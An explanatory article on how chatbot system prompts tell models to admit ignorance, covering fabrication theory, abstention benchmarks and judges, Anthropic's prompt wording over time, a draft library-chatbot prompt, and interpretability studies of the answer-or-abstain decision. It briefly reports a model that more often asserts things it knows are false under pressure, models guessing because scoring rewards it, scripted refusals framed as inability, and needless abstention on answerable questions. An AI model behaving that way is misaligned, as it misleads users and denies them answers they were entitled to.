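# Instructing chatbots to admit ignorance: how the prompts are written and whether models obey them

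## What these instructions ask for and how compliance is counted

A chatbot built on a large language model usually runs under a system prompt, which is text that the chatbot's operator (the deployer) places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users seldom see it. Many system prompts contain an abstention instruction, a line telling the model to admit when it lacks the information a user wants and not to make something up. The same line often adds a redirect, meaning a website or help desk where the user can find the information.

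Suppose a library's chatbot answers from a folder of the library's own pages, which cover opening hours, borrowing rules and late charges. A visitor asks what it costs to replace a lost library card, and no page in the folder mentions that fee. The chatbot may well reply, "A replacement card costs $5. You can pay at the front desk when you pick it up." The reply sounds like something a librarian would say, but the $5 has no source. This is a fabrication, more commonly called a hallucination, which is a specific answer presented as fact that neither the model's knowledge nor its supplied material supports. The reply is still a fabrication if the fee happens to be $5, because the chatbot could just as easily have given the same answer if the fee were $10.

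The instruction asks the model to abstain and then redirect the user, in a reply more like this: "The library pages I have don't list a fee for replacing a card. The front desk can tell you, or you can check the fees page on the library's website."

### Why a model guesses

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches it what answers to questions about fees look like (a dollar sign, a small round number, a mention of the front desk), but not the fee at a particular library.

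Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing errors from the training text would not stop models from fabricating. They treat the model as a classifier that sorts an equal mix of true statements and plausible errors, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. The classifier will often be wrong where the facts follow no pattern, and the rate at which the model produces errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are usually small. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this gives the rule of thumb that a freshly pretrained model should fabricate at least as often as the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should fabricate on at least 20%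 of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. A small library's card fee is much more like a birthday, since it is arbitrary and unlikely to appear often.

Later training is supposed to fix this, and partly does. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

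A model can guess even when asked to answer only if it knows. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to give Kalai's birthday "if you know". In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Because this example covers only one question and one model from early 2025, it doesn't show how often such instructions fail.

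### Answering from memory and from documents

In a closed-book setting, a model answers only from what it learned in training. The library's chatbot instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the folder for passages related to the question, gives them to the model, and asks it to answer from them. This supplies facts the model never learned, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find the answer.

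Search can also miss a page that exists. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions that the stored pages answer and 300 that they don't. For the answerable questions, the search included the right passage in its five results only 91% of the time. A library chatbot that says "the pages I have don't list a fee" may therefore accurately describe the passages it was given, even though another page in the folder lists the fee.

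One of the 300 unanswerable questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki documented the item only after the date at which the researchers froze their stored pages. Three models replied in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B, given passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, replied that the context did not contain the answer.
- Qwen3 32B, also working with retrieved passages, declared that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points.
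- Llama 3.3 70B, working closed-book, answered 8. With passages to read, it abstained.

Thakur and colleagues accept only Gemma's reply as an abstention. They call Qwen's a premise denial, because the model assumes that something doesn't exist if its sources don't mention it. In the library example, a premise denial would be "There is no charge for a replacement card", inferred from pages that never mention a charge. Such an answer is easy to mistake for caution, and it may do more damage than the invented $5 because the visitor has no reason to check it.

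### Ignorance is different from refusal

In ordinary speech, a chatbot "refuses" both when it doesn't know the answer and when it won't help with something dangerous, and some research also uses one word for both. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and groups the reasons by whether they concern the query itself, the model's knowledge, or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, by Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), illustrates each category with a pair of nearly identical requests. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" specifies which film is meant. A model can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but not of *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel. It should write a tutorial on planning a week's meals but not one on picking a front-door lock.

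The library's instruction covers only missing information. A chatbot that could explain lock-picking but declines to is refusing, not abstaining. The two behaviours seem to share some internal mechanisms. When Itai and colleagues pushed the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, along the direction associated with one kind of abstention, the other kinds shifted as well. A change that makes a model more willing to admit ignorance might therefore also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is a reason to count the two separately.

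### How information goes missing

"I don't know" covers several situations that call for different replies. The categories below largely follow *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should not answer outright. The library questions are invented.

| What is wrong | Question to the library's chatbot | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
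| Nobody knows the answer | Will this branch still be open in 2040? | Says that nobody can know yet |
| The answer is newer than the training data | Who is the library's director now? (asked closed-book) | Warns that its information may be old and points to the staff page |
| The documents lack the answer | What does a replacement card cost? | Says the pages don't list it and names the front desk |
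| The question lacks a detail | How long can I keep it? | Asks whether "it" is a book, a film or a laptop |
| The question assumes something false | Why did the library stop lending e-books? (it still lends them) | Corrects the assumption |

These differences matter to anyone writing the instruction. Better search can find the director's name and perhaps the card fee, but it can't answer the question about 2040. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are inherently unanswerable. A flat "I don't have that information" is a poor reply to an underspecified question, because the user has the missing information. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but the model also needs the dog's weight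 to answer.

The rows also overlap. A fee can be missing from the folder because the council set it last week.

Questions that rest on false assumptions are the hardest to score. Correcting the visitor is right if the library's pages show that it lends e-books, but it is a fabrication if the pages don't mention them. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that challenges a false premise as an abstention, whereas Thakur and colleagues count a denial the model can't support as a failure. When Thakur and colleagues recounted their results under a lenient rule that accepts denials, their findings about retrieval held up, but those about newer models and about switching on step-by-step reasoning changed. Percentages from two benchmarks therefore can't be compared without checking how each defines abstention.

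### Two measures

Abstention recall measures how often a model abstains on questions it should not answer. False abstention is abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, and its rate is the share of answerable questions on which this happens.

Suppose the library tests its chatbot on 100 questions, and the library's pages answer only 70 of them. It runs the test once without the abstention instruction and once with it. The numbers here are invented.

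| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the 30 unanswerable questions | 6 | 24 |
| Abstains on the 70 answerable questions | 1 | 9 |
| Abstention recall | 20% | 80% |
| False abstention | 1.4% | 12.9% |

The instruction quadrupled abstention recall, but it also increased needless abstentions ninefold. Neither figure is much use alone, because a chatbot can score 100% on recall by abstaining on every question and avoid needless abstentions by never abstaining.

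Judging the instruction takes both rates and a third number, the share of real questions that are unanswerable. On the test, assuming that every answer to an unanswerable question is a fabrication, the instruction prevents 18 fabrications and causes 8 extra abstentions on answerable questions. That looks like a good trade, but test-writers deliberately include many unanswerable questions. If only 50 of every 1,000 real questions lack an answer in the library's pages, the same two rates mean 30 fabrications prevented and about 109 more visitors sent to the front desk for something the chatbot had in its folder. Whether that is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong fee does compared with a wasted walk, which a benchmark can't determine for the library.

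A question counts as answerable if the pages contain the answer, even if the model would have got it wrong. If the model would have given wrong answers to 2 of the 9 answerable questions it abstained on, the visitors lost only 7 correct answers because of the instruction, and the simple rate of 12.9% overstates the harm. Wen and colleagues' formula for abstention recall counts every wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention. If the chatbot with the instruction answers 61 of the 70 answerable questions and gets 6 wrong, its recall by their formula is 24 / (24 + 6 + 6), or 67%, compared with 80% by the simple count. Both definitions of abstention recall are in use.

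Accuracy, the figure that most leaderboards print, can point the wrong way altogether. Kalai and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but when it gives an answer, it is right about one time in five, while GPT-5-mini is right more than two times in five. Since every SimpleQA question has a known answer, one could also say that GPT-5-mini has a false abstention rate of 63%, but that would be just as misleading as ranking the models by accuracy. When the researchers added a note about the scoring that encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. By abstaining, it had lost roughly one right answer for every ten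 wrong ones it avoided.

### Who decides what counts as an abstention

All of these figures depend on deciding whether each reply abstains. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I don't know", but it wrongly counts "I don't know of any discount, so the fee is $5" as an abstention. It also handles poorly what Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, where an admission that the model can't answer is followed by a supposed answer. People classify such replies more accurately, but slowly. Most recent studies therefore use a second language model, called the judge, and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

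The checks show good but imperfect accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88% of the time and caught 83% of the true abstentions. A similar judge would find about 20 of the library's 24 abstentions, so reported recall would drop from 80% to about 67% even though the chatbot's answers were the same (ignoring any fabrications the judge mistook for abstentions). Their judge's prompt also includes the label showing whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label may be noisy, and seeing this label could influence the judge's decision in close cases.

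The judges' errors lean in different directions across studies. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, the judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 items, each time counting an abstention where the humans saw none. In *DeclineCraft*, the judge matched the human majority on 96% of labels, and most disagreements were over replies that open with an admission of ignorance and then deny the premise. Judging is harder when the judge must decide whether a reply properly explains what is missing. On that task in *Abstain-R1* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with human raters 86% of the time and was stricter than they were, often rejecting borderline explanations that people could still have used.

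Neither measure covers where the chatbot sends the visitor after admitting ignorance. A chatbot that says it doesn't know a card fee and then sends the visitor to a web page that doesn't exist still counts as having abstained correctly.

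## How the instructions are worded in real system prompts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes system prompts for its own chat app. They contain an abstention instruction about the app itself. If a user asks about message limits, prices or how to do something in the app, "Claude says it doesn't know and points to" the company's support site. This wording comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the documentation page for the model Opus 5. (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.)

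### Four components

An abstention instruction can have up to four components, and the Opus 5 prompt has all of them for questions about the app:

- The trigger is the situation in which the instruction applies. Here it is any question about the product or the user's account.
- The required statement is what the model has to admit, in this case that it doesn't know.
- The limit restricts what else the model may say. A nearby sentence rules out instructions on how to use the app.
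- The redirect is the support site.

The table breaks down three more rules in the same way. Two come from the Opus 5 prompt and one from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the page for a more capable model.

| Rule | Trigger | Required statement | Limit | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's medicine (Opus 5) | The medicine is for a child, and Claude can't find the product's label | None spelled out | No dose from memory | The label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor |
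| Current news (Opus 5) | The answer may have changed since training | The information may be outdated | Claude may still give the latest it has | Web search |
| Unsupported details (Fable 5.1) | Claude has no real basis for a figure, name, web address or fact | It doesn't know | No guessing | None |

Some triggers depend on the subject of the question and others on the model's knowledge. A model can recognise a question about message limits without checking that knowledge. To apply the Fable 5.1 rule, it has to judge whether it has a "real basis" for a fact, and if it mistakes a false memory for a real one, it will not apply the rule.

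Many deployers choose this second kind of trigger because it covers every subject at once. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) gave a voting-advice chatbot to 331 people before Germany's 2024 European Parliament election. Its prompt asked the model to suggest websites when it was unsure. They used surveys, conversation logs and interviews to study what voters got out of the chatbot, not whether the model obeyed that instruction.

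The children's medicine rule has a trigger that is easier to check, since Claude either has the label or doesn't. Under a separate part of the rule, Claude asks for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither, much as it should ask for the dog's weight in the prednisone example.

Triggers based on a subject also cover questions the model could have answered. In the Opus 5 prompt, the list of product and account questions ends with "anything related to Claude or Anthropic", but the same prompt lists the current Claude models a few paragraphs earlier. If a user asked for the newest model, a chatbot that took the instruction literally would abstain even though the answer is in its prompt.

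The Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to admit when it can't verify a detail it gives, and to say "I don't know" when it has no real basis for one. Only the second is an abstention, because the first still gives the user an answer. A study that counted both as "expressing uncertainty" would group answers that carry a warning with abstentions.

An instruction can also consist of only a limit. In August 2024, people testing a pre-release version of Apple's macOS found the prompts for its AI features among the system files. One of them, for drafting email replies, included the line "Do not hallucinate," which became a well-known joke. Of the four components, it lacks a trigger that a model could recognise, because a model can't easily tell a fabricated date from a remembered one. It also lacks a redirect that gives the model something to write instead. "Claude doesn't give a number from memory"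 is also a prohibition, but it specifies what to leave out, and the redirect says what to write instead.

A chatbot that redirects users elsewhere may send them to a service that has closed. The Opus 5 prompt includes an instruction to refer people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the helpline of another organisation, NEDA, has closed permanently. Training text presumably contains many pages that recommend the NEDA helpline, so without this correction a model might well keep recommending it.

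The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script over all the recorded Claude prompts and found that the one for Fable 5.1 was the first to include web addresses other than Anthropic's own (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). The new addresses are for three sites about drug safety. For other subjects, a model without search has to supply any address from memory, and the Fable 5.1 rule counts web addresses among the details it treats as doubtful.

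### How Anthropic changed the wording

The first prompts that Anthropic published date from 12 July 2024, as Willison recorded in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). The one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet required Claude to end any answer about a very obscure subject, the kind of information found only once or twice on the internet, with a reminder that it might hallucinate on such questions. Kalai and colleagues later linked rare facts like these to fabrication. Claude could still make up a person's birthday and then add the warning, so the line was a disclaimer instruction rather than an abstention instruction.

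The instruction about product questions was in place by the time of Opus 4.1, an August 2025 model whose prompt is in Anthropic's *System prompts*, an older single-page collection. Claude had to say it didn't know when users asked about message limits, costs, actions within the app or other product matters, and refer them to a support site on Anthropic's domain. Anthropic had updated the address to one on Claude's domain in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

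All three of those prompts also contained the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products." It followed a list of the company's products at the time, and would become false as soon as Anthropic launched another. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) includes the sentence in the November 2025 version but not the January 2026 one. By January the list included Cowork, a desktop tool for automating work with files, and Anthropic instead instructed Claude to say that it didn't know other details about the products, "as these may have changed since this prompt was last edited".

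Here the deployer wrote the premise denial. If a user had asked about Cowork while the November prompt was still in use, a Claude that followed it exactly would have replied that there was no such product. The library could make the same mistake by ending a list of charges with "There are no other fees."

Later versions express the same limit more briefly. In Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), from June, Claude's product knowledge "ends here" because it can't consult the documentation and details may have changed. The instruction about products still had its 2025 wording, which was 43 words long, counting the web address as one. The Opus 5 prompt of July cut it to 26 and changed "Claude should tell them it doesn't know" to "Claude says it doesn't know", which reads as a description of Claude rather than an order.

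Anthropic seems to maintain different wordings for different models at the same time. The short line is not simply the latest version, since Anthropic also used it in the prompt for Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and the longer line is still in the Fable 5.1 prompt of September 2026. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, which already names Fable 5.2 among the current models, keeps the short line unchanged.

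The Opus 5 prompt also contains a notice about events after the model's reliable knowledge ends. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so it might have denied the suspension when a user asked about it, as happened with the copper horse armor in the Minecraft test. In the notice, Anthropic gives Claude the dates, explains that this text is its only source on the events, and instructs it to confirm them and link to the company's statement. Because the situation may have changed since, Claude is also told to search for updates if it can and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site. Willison describes the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

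A notice like this covers one event that the deployer anticipated. For everything else after May, Claude has only the general rule that it "neither confirms nor denies" claims it can't check without search.

The broadest abstention instruction first appeared in the Fable 5.1 prompt of September 2026. If Claude has no real basis for a detail, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". Neither the Fable 5 prompt of June nor the Opus 5 prompt of November has this sentence. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes another new line, which stops Claude from overusing the word "honestly", as a "hot fix" for a habit that was either hard to remove in training or reported too late. The line about guessing may have a similar origin, though Breunig doesn't discuss it. If so, its presence is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 guessed too much without it.

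### When web search is on

According to its current index page, *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes only one version of each prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use unpublished versions. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude. A library that built its chatbot through the API would get none of the wording above and would have to write its own.

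Two prompts in the older collection show how a search can replace a required admission of ignorance. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both had reliable knowledge up to the end of January 2025. If a user asked about something that happened later, Haiku had to say that it couldn't know, and for current news it also had to mention that the user could turn on web search. Sonnet instead had to run a search "without asking for permission".

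In Sonnet's prompt, Anthropic also told the model not to make overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof". For example, failing to find a report of someone's death doesn't show that the person is alive. Likewise, if the library's search returns no page about a card fee, the library may still charge one.

The evidence for the 2026 models comes from unofficial copies. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a comparison that someone posted to a public site, includes a passage requiring Claude to search before it answers any factual question about the present-day world, such as what something costs. Claude must search even when it is confident of the answer. This removes the weakest part of the usual instruction, the need for the model to judge whether its memory is reliable.

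The Fable 5.1 prompt leaves open how long the model should search before it gives up. Breunig, who worked from a leaked copy, found that Anthropic had deleted its earlier guidance, which suggested one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The new wording asks for as many searches as the answer needs and no more. The model can therefore say "I couldn't find it" after one search or ten, and the user may not know which.

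Willison also came across the unpublished text when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt doesn't mention. The model replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, including rules for web search and citations. It could have made this up, but its description agrees with Anthropic's index page. Anyone who tests the Claude app with search on therefore can't tell from the published text which abstention instruction, if any, the model was following.

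### True and scripted ignorance

Claude may not be quite right when it tells a user that it doesn't know what a subscription costs. Many web pages list the price, so the model probably picked up a figure in training, but it can't know whether that figure is still correct. It can accurately say "I don't know the current price," but "I have no information about prices" could be false. The January 2026 wording is better in this respect than the bare "doesn't know" because it includes the reason.

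In its July 2024 system prompts, Anthropic told Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never to identify a person from a photograph. The words "as if" made Willison wonder whether the same models might be better at recognizing faces than he had thought when used through the API without this prompt. If so, Anthropic was telling Claude to present a refusal as an inability.

The Fable 5.1 prompt handles a related problem more honestly, by giving a true reason for not naming people. It says Claude may not use a name the user hasn't given, including one inferred from an email address, because it "has no way to verify" who someone is.

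The difference affects what a test can show. A model can follow the product instruction perfectly by recognising the subject and producing the scripted sentence, even if it has no sense of what it does and doesn't know. High compliance on questions about message limits would therefore be little evidence of how it handles a question about an obscure birthday. Scripted ignorance also makes the phrase less useful to users, because someone who has caught a chatbot denying knowledge it plainly has may stop believing its true denials.

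Deployers also can't rely on the model to reject a false script. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows system prompts that instruct it to assert things it knows to be false. If a library scripts "We have no information about fees" but the fees page is in the folder, the model may repeat the line.

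### What the companies advise

Anthropic now recommends shorter prompts. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), published the same day as the first Opus 5 prompt, reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. Tariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that the newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Anthropic now tries to steer these models through context and relies less on rules like "do not do this".

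Breunig suspects the cause is better instruction following. A model that follows instructions more closely also follows bad ones more closely, and he suggests that the old search numbers may have failed because Claude took them too literally. If that is right, a blunt "never guess" could do more harm in a new model than in an old one, since the new model might abstain whenever it is less than certain. This is an inference from advice about programming, though, and Claude Code seldom handles questions like a library visitor's about a fee.

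The advice still leaves room for detail, and Breunig found places where Anthropic had added some, such as a long definition of which financial facts count as sensitive. He partly blames the stilted prose of earlier models on a rule that discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and he notes that the revised rule includes one. The children's medicine rule, one of the longer rules in the Opus 5 prompt, also includes a reason, which is that even a small error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers.

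OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, included a stricter sample instruction for answering from documents. It gave the model a fixed sentence to use when it lacked the information, even if the user insisted on an answer. A fixed sentence is easy to count in the chat logs and hard for the model to soften. But it doesn't specify what is missing, so the visitor can't tell whether the library's pages omit only the card fee or don't mention cards at all.

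Google's guide to Gemini 3, from late 2025, warned about the opposite error. An open-ended instruction such as "do not guess" or "do not infer" could stop the model from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. Google advised deployers to allow deductions from the supplied text and rule out only outside knowledge. Both guides cover models since replaced by their makers, so the specific warnings may no longer hold.

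### A prompt for the library's chatbot

The following draft applies these lessons to the library. Nobody has tested it.

> Answer visitors' questions from the library pages supplied with each question. The search that supplies them sometimes misses a page. If the pages don't contain the answer, tell the visitor what you couldn't find. Don't fill in a missing fee, date, name or rule from memory, because visitors will act on it. There may be a charge even if the pages don't mention one. You can still pass on relevant information from the pages and do sums with their figures. For whatever is missing, send the visitor to the front desk (phone number). If the question is about money, you can also give the fees page (web address). Don't give any other number or address unless it appears in the supplied pages. Ask the visitor for any detail you need, such as what kind of item they borrowed.

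The instruction applies when the supplied pages don't contain the answer. The model has to compare the question with a few passages, which is a more definite task than judging its own uncertainty. It can still get this wrong, for example by mistaking the charge for a lost book for the lost-card charge.

The required statement describes only the search, so it stays true when the search misses a page, whereas "The library doesn't publish that fee" might then be false. The opening remark about missed pages gives the model a reason for the required wording.

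The ban on filling in details from memory targets the invented $5, and the sentence about charges targets "There is no charge for a replacement card." The permission that follows is meant to keep the model from abstaining too much. A visitor with three overdue books, at 25 cents a day each, should learn that they owe 75 cents a day even though no page contains that figure. If the pages mention that a replacement card requires photo ID, a visitor who asks about the fee should hear about the ID as well.

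The prompt includes the contact details so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training data for them. Someone at the library has to update them when the phone number changes, and should check that the fees page lists the card fee before sending people there.

The final line covers questions such as "How long can I keep it?", which the front desk couldn't answer either without asking what "it" is. But it can lead the chatbot to ask about details that don't affect the answer. If books, films and laptops all had the same loan period, for example, the chatbot could give it without asking which the visitor meant.

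The prompt has no rule for when two pages list different fees, which will eventually happen if the library forgets to delete an old price list. One option is to have the model report both fees with each page's date and refer the visitor to the front desk, but that works only if the pages are dated.

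## How a model comes to say it does not know

The library's prompt tells the chatbot to admit when it can't find something. This instruction can work only if the model's internal signals differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and differ enough to change the reply. Discrimination is how well these signals separate the two kinds of question. The confidence threshold is the level of confidence below which the model abstains.

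Suppose the library could set its chatbot's threshold directly. The first two rows below repeat the invented results from its 100-question test, first without the abstention instruction and then with it.

| Threshold | Abstains on the 30 unanswerable questions | Abstains on the 70 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 1 |
| Medium | 24 | 9 |
| High | 29 | 35 |

All three rows use the same signal, so a higher threshold prevents more fabrications but also withholds more good answers. Only a signal that better separates the two could improve both results, for example by making the model abstain on 28 of the 30 fabrications and 3 of the 70 good answers.

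Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC. This is the chance that the model is more confident on a randomly chosen question it should answer than on a randomly chosen one it shouldn't. Random confidence would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

A prompt should be able to move a model's threshold for abstaining more easily than it can improve the model's discrimination between questions it can and cannot answer. Discrimination depends on what the model learned in training and on any passages in its prompt, and an instruction to abstain adds to neither. But the instruction can change the threshold, because prompt text can easily make one kind of reply more likely than another.

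### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of such a signal, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They turned features up or down in the original model to see whether its replies changed as the tracing predicted.

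One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name and apologised that it couldn't say. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The tracing suggests the following steps:

1. The chat format itself, with a user's turn followed by the assistant's, activates a group of "can't answer" features. Abstaining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
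3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features instead, and these suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport in both cases. They prevail only if the "can't answer" group is quiet.

When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning the same features down for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Underspecified".

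Changing the format changed the answer without any such intervention. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat turns around it, the same model continued with "Pickleball". The model had the same information about Batkin in both formats. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that the text around a question can move the threshold.

The pathway misfires when a name is familiar but the fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model abstained when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The signal seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar,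 which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows what that person wrote. Similarly, a closed-book chatbot might be more likely to invent a card fee for the New York Public Library than for a small-town library, even if it knows neither fee.

The model mainly fails to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Because the features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, a stricter threshold could in principle block the invented paper and still allow the answer "Basketball". The study didn't address whether an instruction to abstain has that effect.

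The account is also incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features didn't make the model abstain about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### The commit-abstain circuit

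In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the same decision in more models, testing ten open-weight models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. One contains questions with no definite answer, one pairs questions with passages that may lack the answer, and one has multi-step questions with documents that may not include all those needed to answer.

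Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next token (a word or part of one). Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention. They call the result the commit-abstain margin. If it is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

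The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models fabricated answers despite this usable signal, and the margin itself favoured answering on 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

To find where a model makes the decision, the researchers attached a dial, running from 0 (fully off) to 1 (fully on), to every attention head (a part that moves information between words) and every MLP layer (a part that processes it at each word). They adjusted all the dials together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the process twice, once with a pressure pushing every dial on and once with a pressure pushing every dial off. Most dials moved in whichever direction they were pushed. The circuit consists of the few components whose dials did not,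 a median of 5.2% of those in a model.

Nguyen and colleagues use "commitment-promoting" for the components that stayed on and "abstention-promoting" for those that stayed off. The first group tends to act in earlier layers than the second. In their account, the push to answer builds first, and the correction often comes too late and is too weak to reverse it.

Their interventions fit the distinction between discrimination and threshold rather well:

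- Removing the abstention-promoting components turned 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but AUROC fell by only 0.03. The threshold moved and the ranking of questions hardly changed.
- Removing the commitment-promoting components cut AUROC by 0.17 on average, and in one model from 0.73 to 0.40. Removing random components of the same number cut it by about 0.07.
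- Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold raised abstention recall from 70% to 80%, and false abstention from 32% to about 42%.

The last result is the trade-off in the library's table. Even amplifying one group a thousandfold didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions, while amplifying the other group tenfold almost eliminated false abstention.

The labels may be misleading. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components also made the models answer more often, although these components are supposed to promote answering. The researchers explain this by saying that the components keep the two kinds of question separate, so "discriminating" might describe them better. A correction that comes too late can explain only one kind of error. It does not explain why the models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered from the information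 available.

The study then trained a small additional network that takes each component of the circuit as a separate input, whereas the model adds them up. On held-out questions, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 and the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%, while false abstention fell from 32% to 13%. Both kinds of error can therefore fall together, because the model's parts hold more information than its final decision uses. But the network needs access to those parts, which a library using a company's API doesn't have.

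Nguyen and colleagues restrict their claims to unanswerable questions. They don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered birthday, and their list of abstaining tokens includes only common phrasings.

### Moving the threshold with a weak signal

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows most clearly how far the two quantities can diverge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the model's high-confidence choices from its low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that pattern as the model worked through 500 new questions.

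The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the third of questions it still answered in the cautious state was 59.2%, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. If its confidence signal had been good, the questions it still answered in the cautious state should have been mostly ones it knew.

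The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from a change in the model's confidence and about a quarter from a change in how it acted on a given confidence. The distinction makes little difference to the user, since lowering every confidence by the same amount has the same result as raising the threshold for answering.

The signal that drives abstention may not be the best available indicator of whether an answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in four models in two ways, from the probabilities of the answer options and by asking the model to rate its answer. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but adding them to the probabilities helped to predict when a model would abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reaches the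 conclusion in its title. A stated confidence of 90% may mainly indicate that the model is going to answer.

### Why scoring rewards a low threshold

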